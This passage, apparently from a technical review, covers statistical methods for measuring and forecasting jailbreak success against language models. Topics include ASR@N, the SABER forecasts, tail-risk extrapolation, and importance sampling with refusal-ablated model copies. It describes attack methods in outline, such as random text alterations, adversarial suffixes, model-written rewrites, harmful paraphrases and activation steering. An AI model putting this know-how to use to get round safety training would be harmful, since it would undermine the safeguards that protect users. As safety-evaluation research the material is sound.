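A fault in the testing software can effectively turn a whole search into a single attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* reports this problem in its own experiments. One attack used a fixed template, so it sent the same prompt in all 100 attempts at a request. The target model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed random seed, so the only remaining variation came from small rounding differences, which depended on how the server grouped requests.

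The researchers noticed the problem when they counted the different prompts the attack had sent for each request and found only one. Reading the individual outputs would not have exposed it, since each was a real response from the model. The average success rate was still valid for a single attempt, but ASR@100 did not measure what an attacker could achieve with 100 different tries. When they checked 95 sets of stored results, they found the same fault in six of the 18 sets from the latest round and in some from three earlier rounds. They then set the temperature to 1.0 for every attack and reran the latest round.

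They recommend a simple check that uses only the stored outputs. For each request, the tester calculates

number of distinct outputs / N

and then takes the median over all requests. If 100 attempts all give the same output, the ratio is 0.01. In the main experiments, it was between 0.97 and 1.00 after the repair.

A working search can also produce a low ratio. A safety filter usually returns the same message whenever it blocks an attempt, so 100 different prompts can produce 100 identical outputs if the filter blocks them all. A model that refuses in a standard phrase has a similar effect. In one group of repaired experiments, such refusals lowered the ratio to 0.79. The researchers therefore treat a low ratio as a warning and don't automatically reject the results. The tester can then count the distinct prompts, look at the temperature and seed, and repeat the check with the filter turned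 off.

A high ratio doesn't prove independence either. Two long outputs count as distinct if they differ by one word, and rounding alone can cause that difference. In Larsen's tests, Qwen 2.5 7B usually varied its outputs even at temperature 0. A search that repeats one attempt on such a model could pass the check, so the tester should look at the settings even when the ratio is high.

### How alike are a model's outputs?

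Studies of creative writing suggest that models repeat themselves even at ordinary sampling settings. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended prompts to each of 25 models and drew 50 responses per prompt at temperature 1. They measured the similarity between the responses' embeddings, where 1 is the closest match. In 79% of model-prompt pairs, the average similarity exceeded 0.8. Between different models, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. They warn that combining models may therefore add less variety than it seems to.

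Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these figures exaggerate the repetition. Jiang and colleagues' baseline was the similarity between responses to unrelated prompts, about 0.11, but sensible responses to the same prompt share a topic and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses to the same prompt that expressed different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of pairs exceeded 0.8.

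Some repetition remained after this correction. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 about two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. Schaeffer and colleagues also asked 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time. Of the 750 responses, 80.5% compared time to a river, and the rest included many rarer comparisons. Across 12 topics, the most effective prompt changes lowered the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%, but didn't clearly increase the number of different ideas.

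Rare responses matter most in safety testing, but they barely affect the average similarity between outputs. If one of 100 outputs is unsafe and the rest are nearly identical refusals, only 99 of the 4,950 possible pairs (2%) include the unsafe output, so the average similarity would be almost the same without it. A tester therefore can't judge from average similarity whether further sampling is worthwhile.

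### Generators that keep using the same approach

Training a generator to succeed can make its prompts more alike. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) measured this in three runs with a 14-billion-parameter attacker. The attacker's reward depended only on success, and the target model was also trained to resist the attacks. For each of 26 test requests, Tava took eight prompts and calculated the average distance between their embeddings.

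By the end of training, this distance had fallen to between 61% and 63% of its original value. Meanwhile, the attacker's single-attempt success rate against the original target rose by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, the prompts first became more varied, with the distance reaching 141% and 166% of its starting value. The lasting loss of variety came only near the end, so a tester who checked early in training would have missed it.

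Tava decided when to stop after seeing intermediate results, which makes the statistical margins less reliable, but the three runs ended very close together. The experiment had no comparison run with a reward for variety, so it doesn't show how much of the decline such a reward would prevent.

A narrower generator will succeed on more requests, despite its similar prompts, if its usual approach raises p on most of them. But its search may cover fewer kinds of harm. *Active Attacks* (2025) reports that prompts from several earlier training methods fell into a single category of harm, while its own method reached six of 11 categories. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) makes variety an explicit goal for an automated attacker, partly because developers can then train a model against one attacker instead of many specialized ones.

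### Using several generators

A second generator helps most when it succeeds on requests where the first one fails. Suppose two generators each have a p of 5% on half of the requests and zero on the other half. If they succeed on the same half, 50 attempts from each will break 49.7% of requests, the same share as 100 attempts from one generator. If they succeed on opposite halves, the same 100 attempts will break 92.3%.

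Splitting the attempts between two generators often lowers the first one's success rate only slightly, because success rates rise slowly with the number of attempts. In the Beta example, cutting one generator's attempts from 100 to 50 lowers its success rate from 34.5% to 29.9%. Giving the other 50 attempts to a second generator is worthwhile if the requests that only the second one breaks make up more than 4.6% of all requests.

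Different models may not provide this much variety, since they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a multiple-choice question wrong, they frequently choose the same wrong option. Agreement was greater between more accurate models and between models with shared characteristics, such as the same developer. But two models with no publicly known connection also chose the same wrong option on over 99% of the questions that both got wrong.

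*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models and shows how such agreement affects different measures. The majority answer was correct on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but at least one model was correct on 98.4%. Correlation lowered this last figure. All 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of questions, whereas 15 independent models that were each wrong 40% of the time would all be wrong on about one question in a million. Correlation reduces the benefit of averages and votes more. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine grader models was worth only about two independent ones.

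Correlations between pairs of models aren't enough to predict how often all the models fail on the same problem. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems, and all of them failed on 17 problems (5.2%). A standard statistical model that used every pairwise correlation predicted 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small number, but even the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, 3.0%, is above the prediction.

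Chen also proves that pairwise correlations can't determine this number when there are three or more models. Suppose three prompts each work half the time, and knowing whether one worked doesn't help predict whether another did. If all three are independent, they all fail 12.5% of the time. But if the number of successes is always odd, they never all fail, and if it is always even, they all fail 25% of the time. The success rates are the same in all three cases, and the pairwise correlations are all zero.

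Chen concludes that combining models helps when they fail on different questions, and that simply adding more models does little. For red-teaming, this suggests choosing a second generator by how many requests it breaks that the first does not, even if its overall success rate is lower. A tester can count these by running both generators on a small set of requests with the same total number of attempts. Question-answering results can't replace this test, because two models that make the same mistakes in mathematics or law might still write quite different attacks.

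## Predicting large budgets from small ones

Making 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests produces about 1.6 million outputs, and a grader has to label every one. Most testers can generate and grade only a small fraction of that, so they run a small test and estimate what a larger one would find. They may need to predict the results of more attempts at the same requests, to represent a persistent attacker, or of more requests from the same source, to represent a large deployment.

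A forecast for more attempts depends on the smallest values in the distribution of p, which belong to the requests that break last, while a forecast for more requests depends on the largest values, which the tester has probably not seen yet.

### Extending a straight line

The simplest way to forecast is to assume that the power law continues. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* calculated the average success rate at various values of N up to 1,000, dropped the first five points, and fitted a straight line to log(−log(ASR@N)) against log N. It then extended the line to 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts missed the measured rates by an average of 4.6 percentage points (4.4 for text, 6.3 for images and 2.5 for audio).

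An error of 4.4 points is fairly large compared with the change being forecast. For example, the curve fitted to Claude 3.5 Sonnet rises by only about 15 points between 1,000 and 10,000 attempts.

*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) lists four faults in this kind of fit. The points on the curve aren't independent, because they all come from the same stored outputs. They also differ in precision, which ordinary line fitting ignores. Some benchmarks don't follow a power law. Those that do may follow it only at large N, which a small test doesn't reach.

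The last fault can ruin a forecast even when every measurement is perfect. Suppose the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts is

0.9/N + 0.1/N^0.1

This share is 100% when N is 1 and 17% when N is 10. A straight line through those two points on logarithmic scales predicts that 0.5% of requests will remain unbroken after 1,000 attempts. The true figure is 5.1%, because the second term contributes little at first but shrinks slowly, and eventually accounts for nearly all the unbroken requests.

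In Kazdan and colleagues' tests, the straight line did very badly and often predicted success rates above 100%. But the formula they give for it uses the logarithm of the success rate, while *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* uses the logarithm of −log(ASR@N), which keeps predictions from exceeding 100%. The tests therefore probably make the *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* version look worse than it is.

### Fitting the distribution of p

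The alternative is to estimate how p varies between requests and calculate the curve from that. However, 100 attempts can't distinguish a p of 0.1% from a p of 0.01%, since both will usually produce no successes. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* therefore groups requests into ranges of p. The tester can count the requests in the lowest range without knowing their exact p, and chooses a distribution that puts about the right share of requests there. On artificial data with a known exponent, this method's error in estimating the exponent was about a tenth of the straight-line fit's.

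Kazdan and colleagues found that this method's forecasts were still too low at large N, which they attribute to the grouping. They replaced it with a beta-binomial fit, which directly uses each request's number of successes and attempts. Feng and colleagues independently based their forecasting method, SABER, on the same fit.

### SABER step by step

Feng and colleagues begin by making n attempts at each request and counting the successes. They assume that the values of p follow a Beta distribution with parameters α and β. The probability of seeing exactly k successes in n attempts at a randomly chosen request is then

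C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β)

where B is the beta function, a standard function that software can calculate. Multiplying these probabilities over all the requests gives the likelihood, which is the probability of the whole set of counts. A program searches for the α and β that make the likelihood as large as possible. A request with no successes in 100 attempts therefore counts as evidence that its p is small, not that its p is zero.

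The last step uses the power law that a Beta distribution produces. For large N, the unbroken share is a constant times N^(−α). The constant is the same at n and at N, so it cancels out when one share is divided by the other:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α

Feng and colleagues call this version anchored because it starts from the success rate measured at n attempts. It needs only α from the fit, and using the measured rate corrects some of the error if the Beta distribution isn't quite right.

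For example, when the attack that randomly alters spelling and capitalization is used on GPT-4.1-mini, the fitted α is 0.37. The fitted distribution gives a success rate of about 77% after 100 attempts, which leaves 23% of requests unbroken. The predicted unbroken share after 1,000 attempts is (100/1,000)^0.37 × 23%, or 0.43 × 23%, which is about 10%. The predicted success rate is therefore 90%, compared with a measured rate of 92.6%.

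### How well SABER did

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 12 combinations of three attacks, two target models and two graders, using 159 HarmBench requests. The target models were Llama 3.1 8B, from 2024, and GPT-4.1-mini, from 2025. They made 10,000 attempts per request to establish the true rates, then drew 100 of those attempts at random and used them to forecast ASR@1000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for their baseline. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25, but the individual results average 1.66.)

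The baseline, the shortcut described earlier, is easy to beat. It puts each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^N. A request with one success in 100 attempts gets a p of 1%, and so a predicted chance of more than 99.99% within 1,000 attempts. A request with no successes gets a p of zero, and so a predicted chance of zero. The baseline's forecast for 1,000 attempts is therefore almost exactly the overall success rate already measured at 100. Its error of 12.04 points is roughly how much that rate rose between 100 and 1,000 attempts, and SABER predicted most of the rise. Feng and colleagues also tried the straight line from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, which is a fairer comparison, and the anchored formula did better than that too.

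A forecast can miss the success rate by only a few percentage points and still be far off on the number of requests that the attack fails to break. For Jailbreak-R1, an attack in which a trained model rewrites the request, SABER forecast a success rate of 96.4% on Llama 3.1 8B with one of the graders. The true rate was 98.7%, only 2.3 points higher, but the forecast implied almost three times as many unbroken requests as there actually were.

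Nine of the 12 forecasts were too low, one was exact and two were too high. Underestimates are more dangerous because they make a model look safer than it is. SABER holds the exponent fixed at α, so its forecasts should be too low if the exponent keeps rising with N, as it does when p has a log-normal distribution.

Accuracy depends more on the number of requests than on the number of attempts at each. In a simulation with a total of 10,000 attempts, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten attempts at each of 1,000 requests. HarmBench has too few requests for that, so a tester using it has to make more attempts at each. Cutting the number of requests from 159 to 40, with 100 attempts at each, raised the average error from 1.7 points to 2.9.

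### When the ranking of two attacks reverses

A forecast matters most when the result at small N points the wrong way, as in Feng and colleagues' comparison on GPT-4.1-mini, where random alterations started behind but were ahead by 15 attempts. The other attack was ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text that an attacker adds to a request. The fitted distributions explain the reversal:

| | ADV-LLM | Random alterations |
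|---|---|---|
| α | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Average p, from the fit | 27% | 15% |
| ASR@15, from the fit | 52% | 56% |
| ASR@1000, measured | 75% | 93% |

ADV-LLM has a high average p because it works very often on some requests, but on many others it almost never works. Random alterations work less often on the easy requests and leave fewer that are nearly impossible. A larger α means that the unbroken share shrinks faster. (Feng and colleagues write at one point that a small α makes risk grow faster, but their formula implies the opposite.)

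The ranking of target models can also change as the number of samples grows. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent 313 undisguised harmful requests to several open models. Llama 3.1 8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5 7B, but the order changed after 1,000 samples per request. After 10,000 samples, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of requests and Qwen to 64%.

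The anchored formula can also be turned around to estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a target success rate:

N ≈ n × ((1 − ASR@n) / (1 − target))^(1/α)

Feng and colleagues give three examples of using 200 attempts per request to predict how many it would take to reach 95%. The formula predicted 466, 382 and 197 attempts, and the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223. None of these is far above 200. For much larger numbers of attempts, the exponent 1/α greatly magnifies any error in α. In the worked example above, reaching 95% would take about 6,000 attempts if α is 0.37, but about 9,900 if α is 0.33.

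### Giving more attempts to harder requests

Making the same number of attempts at every request wastes many of them. A request with a p of 25% and one with a p of 75% will both almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000 attempts, so telling them apart doesn't improve the forecast. Kazdan and colleagues therefore use the results so far to choose which request to try next. Their program picks the request with the fewest successes. It breaks ties by picking the one with the fewest attempts, and then at random.

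Choosing requests this way doesn't bias the beta-binomial fit, because the choice depends only on results the program has already recorded and the fit allows each request to have a different number of attempts.

Suppose a benchmark has 90 easy requests with a p of 30% and ten extremely hard ones, and the tester has a budget of 10,000 attempts. Dividing the budget equally gives each request 100 attempts. Under the new rule, the program stops trying a request after its first success as long as any other request still has none. Each easy request needs about 3.3 attempts on average to reach that point, so the easy requests use about 300 attempts and leave about 970 for each hard one. With 90 hard requests and ten easy ones, each hard request gets only about 111 attempts. Kazdan and colleagues likewise found little or no benefit when most requests were hard.

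The researchers tested the whole method on stored results from mathematics, programming and jailbreaking, with 10,000 samples for each problem. For some models, its mean squared error was less than a tenth of the other methods' with the same number of samples, so its typical error was about a third as large. The researchers acknowledge that it is hard to tell from these data how much of the improvement comes from the sampling rule.

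An artificial test shows how much the fit and the sampling rule each contributed. It used 64 problems, with p spread evenly between 0 and 1, and only 256 attempts in all. With equal sampling, switching from the grouped fit to the beta-binomial fit cut the typical error in the forecast for 1,000 attempts from about 17 percentage points to 0.4. Adding the sampling rule reduced it to about 0.2. The beta-binomial fit therefore accounted for nearly all the improvement, but it had an advantage in this test because an even spread is itself a Beta distribution.

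### More requests from the same source

Before a model's release, even a realistic test is too small to include the model's rarest failures. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that OpenAI's simulation of deployment, which estimates how often a model misbehaves on realistic prompts, loses precision when the behavior is rare enough.

Jones and colleagues forecast these failures from each prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a single output is unsafe. A prompt that has never produced an unsafe output may have a p of one in a million or one in a hundred, and that difference is informative even if the test contains no failures. They forecast worst-query risk (the highest p among n prompts), aggregate risk (the chance of at least one failure when each prompt is sampled once), and behavior frequency (the share of prompts whose p exceeds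 a chosen threshold, such as 50%).

All three depend on how p behaves among the most dangerous prompts. To study these, Jones and colleagues first convert each p into a score by taking logarithms twice:

score = −log(−log p)

A p of one in a million becomes a score of −2.63, a p of 1% becomes −1.53, and a p of 50% becomes 0.37. The score can be any number and always converts back to a probability between 0 and 1, so a line drawn through the scores can never predict a p outside that range.

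Next, they rank the scores. In a test of m prompts, the share of all prompts that would score above the i-th highest is about i/(m + 1). They take the ten highest scores, plot the logarithm of this share against the score, and fit a straight line. To forecast the worst of n prompts, they find the score at which the line reaches a share of 1/n and convert that score back to a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approximately follows one of three standard patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, for which this plot becomes straight at high scores.

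The assumption implies that −log p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 typically has a p of 10^−6, and the worst in 1,000 has a p of 10^−5. Then −log p has fallen to 5/6 of its value. Multiplying by 5/6 for each further tenfold increase gives a p of 10^−4.2 for the worst in 10,000, 10^−3.5 for the worst in 100,000 and 10^−2.9, or about one in 800, for the worst in a million.

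### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on the prompts they had generated about 19 dangerous substances, using two Claude models from 2024 and their versions from before safety training. In most of the experiments, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which software can calculate without sampling any outputs. They made forecasts from samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared them with the true worst case among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts.

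For comparison, they also fitted a bell curve to all the scores in each test. They call this the log-normal method, and it assumes that −log p is log-normal, whereas Biroli's model assumes that p itself is. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was ten times too high or too low.

| Forecast | Line through the ten highest scores | Log-normal method |
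|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Behavior frequency | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The line was more accurate than the log-normal method on all three measures, probably because that method's bell curve depends mostly on ordinary prompts, which provide little information about the most dangerous ones. The line also gave false reassurance less often, underestimating worst-query risk in 34% of forecasts, compared with 72% for the log-normal method.

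The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, but 72% were within a factor of ten of the truth. The remaining 28% must therefore have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average, so the method usually works but sometimes fails badly. Larger tests reduced the average error, from about 2.0 orders of magnitude with 100 prompts to 1.3 with 1,000, and 86% of the forecasts that extrapolated from 900 prompts to 90,000 were within a factor of ten.

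The probability of one sentence is a poor estimate of the chance of a harmful answer, since a model can give the same instructions in many different words. So in a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues drew at least 100 outputs for each of 10,000 prompts and counted how many contained a key term. Their forecasts of worst-query risk were off by an average of only 0.17 orders of magnitude. But these forecasts extended only to 10,000 prompts, and the probabilities were much larger, which leaves less room for error when measured in orders of magnitude.

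The forecasts can also help a red team choose a generator. The researchers compared a cheap model with a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt, and used the forecasts to predict which would find the more dangerous prompt for the same money. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the more common winner. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

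### Where the forecasts can fail

A forecast for more attempts at the same requests depends almost entirely on the requests that haven't broken yet. In the worked example, about 36 of the 159 requests produced no successes in 100 attempts, and SABER predicts that more than half of them will break by 1,000. That prediction is based on the results of the other requests. If many of those succeeded only once or twice, some of the 36 can probably succeed too and just happened not to in 100 attempts. The 36 requests' own results can't show this, because a request with a p of 0.3% would probably fail all 100 times, just like one that can never succeed.

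This reasoning becomes weaker as p gets smaller, and the assumed distribution then determines the answer. The earlier Beta and log-normal examples are almost identical at 100 attempts but far apart at 10,000, and a tester with 100 attempts per request can't easily tell which is right. Feng and colleagues used statistical tests to check the Beta distribution and found it acceptable in nine of their 12 combinations. Their largest forecasting error, 6 points, was in one of the other three.

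Some requests may also be unbreakable, for example because a filter always blocks them. Under a Beta distribution, every request eventually breaks, so the forecast always approaches 100%. Feng and colleagues describe an extension in which a fixed share of requests has a p of exactly zero, so the curve levels off below 100%. But estimating that share requires distinguishing impossible requests from very hard ones, which a small test does poorly. Kazdan and colleagues illustrate this with a benchmark in which half the problems are easy and half are impossible. With equal sampling, the forecasts were too high because the fit treated some impossible problems as merely difficult.

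Jones and colleagues' method has a similar weakness at the other end of the distribution. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) divide the method's error into three parts. The first is random noise from having only ten points, which tends to make forecasts too high. This fits Jones and colleagues' finding that overestimates were more common than underestimates. The second is curvature, because the true plot may bend away from the line in either direction. The third comes from rare kinds of prompt missing from the test set, and it makes forecasts too low.

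For example, suppose one prompt in 10,000 uses an unusual format that gives it a p of 10%, and every other prompt has a p below one in a million. A test of 1,000 prompts has only about a 10% chance of including the unusual format. In the other 90% of tests, the ten highest scores all come from ordinary prompts, so the line through them does not reflect the danger. A deployment with 100,000 prompts would include about ten in the unusual format.

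Schwarzer and Niekum found such underestimates in practice. They used toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, to forecast the highest probability that a model's response would begin with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all 11 models tested, which had between 270 million and 32 billion parameters. In one of the worse cases, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by a factor of about 60. They had split the prompts at random, so a change in users can't explain the error.

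One proposal is to train the model to have a more predictable tail. During training, a program repeatedly makes a forecast from a small set of prompts, compares it with the results on a large set, and adjusts the model to reduce the error. In two artificial tests, this cut the forecast's squared error by factors of 14 and 60 without making the worst failures more likely.

No method based on a fixed set of results can account for an attacker who changes approach. SABER's α is specific to one combination of attack, target model, grader and benchmark, so the forecast no longer applies if any of them changes. Nguyen and colleagues point out that p can change during an adaptive attack, where each prompt depends on earlier replies. Kazdan and colleagues exclude such attacks from their method for the same reason.

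Jones and colleagues likewise assume that the prompts in deployment come from the same source as those in the test. But users may find new purposes for a model after its release. Their wording may also differ from the test's, and Angell and colleagues found that harmless-looking rewrites of a request could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts during deployment by measuring p for new prompts as they arrive and watching how the highest values grow. A provider could then notice a gradual change in its users, but could not anticipate an attack that nobody has yet tried.

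## Measuring failure rates too small for plain sampling

Jones and colleagues mostly based their forecasts on the probability of one fixed sentence, because measuring each prompt's p by sampling would have taken too many outputs. Two families of statistical methods can reduce that number. Importance sampling draws outputs from a model altered to fail more often, then corrects the estimate for the alteration. Splitting breaks the path to a rare failure into a chain of less rare steps.

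### What plain sampling costs

In n independent outputs, the number of failures averages np, and its standard deviation is close to √(np) when p is small. Dividing one by the other gives the relative error of the estimate:

relative error ≈ 1 / √(np)

The precision therefore depends only on how many failures the tester expects to see. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which means sampling about 100/p outputs. For a single request, that is a million outputs when p = 0.0001 and 100 million when p = 0.000001.

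Putting an upper bound on the failure rate p takes far fewer samples than estimating it. By the rule of three, if 30,000 sampled outputs contain no failures, the 95% upper bound on p is 0.0001. But a developer who wants to know whether new training has halved a failure rate needs an estimate of the rate before and after.

Testers need far fewer samples if they accept a rougher estimate. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) suggest about a million samples for a failure probability of 0.00001, which would produce about ten failures and a relative error of 32%.

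### Importance sampling step by step

The tester first alters the target model so that failures become common, and draws k outputs from the altered version. A grader labels each output. Each failure then counts in proportion to how likely the target model was to produce it, compared with the altered model:

estimated p = (1/k) × Σ h(x) × P(x) / Q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if output x is a failure and 0 if it isn't, P(x) is the output's probability under the target model, and Q(x) is its probability under the altered model. The ratio P(x)/Q(x) is the output's weight. The estimate is right on average because the altered model produces x with probability Q(x), which cancels the Q(x) in the weight and leaves P(x).

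Suppose the bookshop assistant can give away an ending in two ways, by naming the culprit or by describing the arrest:

| Output | Target model | Altered model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names the culprit | 0.00005 | 0.2 | 0.00025 |
| Describes the arrest | 0.00015 | 0.3 | 0.0005 |
| Gives nothing away | 0.9998 | 0.5 | not needed |

In 1,000 outputs from the altered model, about 200 name the culprit and 300 describe the arrest. Their weights add up to 200 × 0.00025 + 300 × 0.0005, or 0.2, and dividing by 1,000 gives 0.0002, which is the target model's true failure rate. A relative error of 10% requires about 120 outputs with this method and about 500,000 with plain sampling.

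The ideal altered model would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the target model does. Every weight would then equal p, so a single output would give p exactly. Nobody can build that model without already knowing p, so researchers try to approximate it.

### When a few weights dominate

Suppose the altered model names the culprit half the time but describes the arrest only once in 100,000 outputs. Failures that name the culprit have a weight of 0.0001, and failures that describe the arrest have a weight of 15. In 99% of tests with 1,000 outputs, no output describes the arrest and the estimate is about 0.00005, a quarter of the true rate. In nearly all the others, one output does and the estimate jumps to about 0.015, which is 75 times the true rate. The average over many tests is still correct, but almost every test underestimates the true rate. If the altered model never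 describes the arrest, the estimate stays at a quarter of the true rate however many outputs the tester draws.

Long outputs make the weights less stable. An output's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so its weight is a product of one ratio per token. If each ratio is 1.02, the weight of a 500-token output is about 20,000.

A common warning sign is a low effective sample size, which is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. With 99 weights of 1 and one of 99, it is about four, so the 100 outputs count as about four equally weighted ones. But this check uses only the outputs the tester has drawn. In the bookshop test that misses the arrests, all 500 or so failures have the same weight, so the effective sample size among them is as high as possible.

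### Small models and single tokens

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) sets out the problem for language models at a scale small enough to check. Its three models had one, two and four layers and always chose the highest-scoring token, so all the randomness came from the prompts. Each prompt was a string of tokens drawn independently from one of eight kinds, such as English words or pieces of Python code. The rare event was the model choosing one particular token next. The rate was therefore the share of random prompts that led to that token, whereas p in the bookshop example is a share of the outputs to one prompt.

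The researchers ran about 4.3 billion prompts of each kind through each model to find the true rates. They chose target tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000, then gave each estimation method about 65,000 runs of the model. With that few runs, plain sampling would usually not produce the target token even once.

"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests two forms of importance sampling. The first samples each position in the prompt independently, favoring tokens that tend to raise the target token's score. The second takes a random walk through whole prompts, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that raise the score together. It borrows its search steps from the GCG attack.

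The alternative was to extrapolate from the model's internal values without finding any prompt that triggers the event. The better of two such methods records the values just before the final layer for 65,000 prompts and splits each record into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, creating about 4.3 billion artificial records, and calculates what share of them would produce the target token. This assumes the two parts are independent, which is only roughly true.

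Wu and Hilton scored each estimate by r − log r − 1, where r is the true rate divided by the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. A single best guess for all tokens stands in for plain sampling:

| Average error | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Recombined internal values | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
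| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling was the most accurate at every size, and its random-walk version did best on the two larger models, probably because interactions between tokens matter more there. The researchers are still interested in extrapolation, because importance sampling requires finding failures first. Their example is a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, a scrambled code of fixed length. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is practically impossible, but that code's probability is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random.

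Single tokens are an unrealistic target, as Wu and Hilton acknowledge, since a developer worried about one token could just block it.

### Estimating harmful answers with an unsafe copy

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to whole harmful answers. For a fixed request, they estimated the chance that one output from the target model is harmful. Their altered model was the target with its tendency to refuse weakened by activation steering. They compared the target's internal values on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusal, then partly removed that direction while the model ran.

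Stronger steering produces more harmful outputs but also makes the altered model less like the target, so the weights vary more. Two adjustments limit this variation. The first mixes the steered model's token probabilities with the target's. If the target contributes a tenth of the mixture, no token's ratio can exceed ten. The second switches back to the target model after a certain number of tokens, so every later token has a ratio of 1 and adds no variation. A program chooses the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point using a tenth of the requests, and the researchers use those settings for all of them.

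They tested the method on five open models from 2024 and 2025, using the 313 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark that they had used to compare Llama and Qwen. They checked the estimates against the 10,000 ordinary outputs they had drawn for each request. Of the most resistant models, Olmo 3 7B gave at least one harmful answer to 17.9% of requests and Phi-4 to 27.1%, though their single most likely outputs were harmful for only 0.3% and 1.0%.

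For most requests, estimates from 1,000 outputs of the altered model were close to those from the 10,000 ordinary outputs. Angell and colleagues conclude that their method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 are enough to estimate a p of about 0.0001.

The evidence is weaker when p is 0.0001 than at higher rates. At 0.0001, 10,000 ordinary outputs contain one failure on average, compared with about ten at 0.001, and have a 37% chance of containing none. The researchers excluded requests with no failures from the comparison, so a request with a p of 0.0001 appears only if it happened to produce at least one. They acknowledge that the ordinary estimates are unreliable for very small p.

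Another experiment gives some independent support for the estimates by showing that they can identify more dangerous wordings. The researchers estimated p for 25 plain paraphrases of each request, none using jailbreak techniques, and picked the one with the highest estimate. For a subset of 100 requests, they then drew 100 ordinary outputs for the original and the chosen paraphrase. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the originals and 61% of the paraphrases, and Phi-4 did so for 5% and 31%.

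The smallest estimates have no comparable support. One request to Phi-4 has an estimated p of five in a trillion, so plain sampling would produce on average one failure in about 200 billion outputs. The altered model may have produced only harmful answers that Phi-4 almost never gives and missed more likely ones.

The method requires the model's weights, and its results depend on the grader used to identify harmful outputs. Angell and colleagues tested only single-turn requests to models that don't reason before answering. They describe how to extend the method to reasoning models, but the weight would then have to cover every token of the reasoning as well as the answer, which could make it much less stable.

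### Retraining the altered model

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, object that the steering method needs examples of the failure to tune the altered model, and that getting those examples is the main difficulty when the failure is rare enough. They instead train a copy of the model, using a stand-in score that shows whether the copy is getting closer to producing the failure even when the failure never occurs. A penalty, whose strength depends on the effective sample size, keeps the copy close to the original.

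They tested the method on more than 300 events with known probabilities, some as rare as one in a billion. In the simplest group, the event was the appearance of particular tokens. For events in this group rarer than one in ten million, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, counting the computation used for training. Once trained on GPT-2 Small, it needed 128 outputs per estimate, and for a typical event 95% of the estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true probability.

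A factor of 16 is a large error, but plain sampling with 128 outputs would almost always give an estimate of zero. The bigger doubt is whether the method works for harmful answers from a modern chatbot. Yang and colleagues tested it on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and Gemma 2, which has 2.6 billion. They chose small models because checking the estimates takes so many samples.

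### Splitting a rare event into steps

Splitting doesn't need an altered model. It needs a score that measures how close an output is to failure. A chance of one in 10,000 can be broken into four chances of one in ten:

0.0001 = 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1

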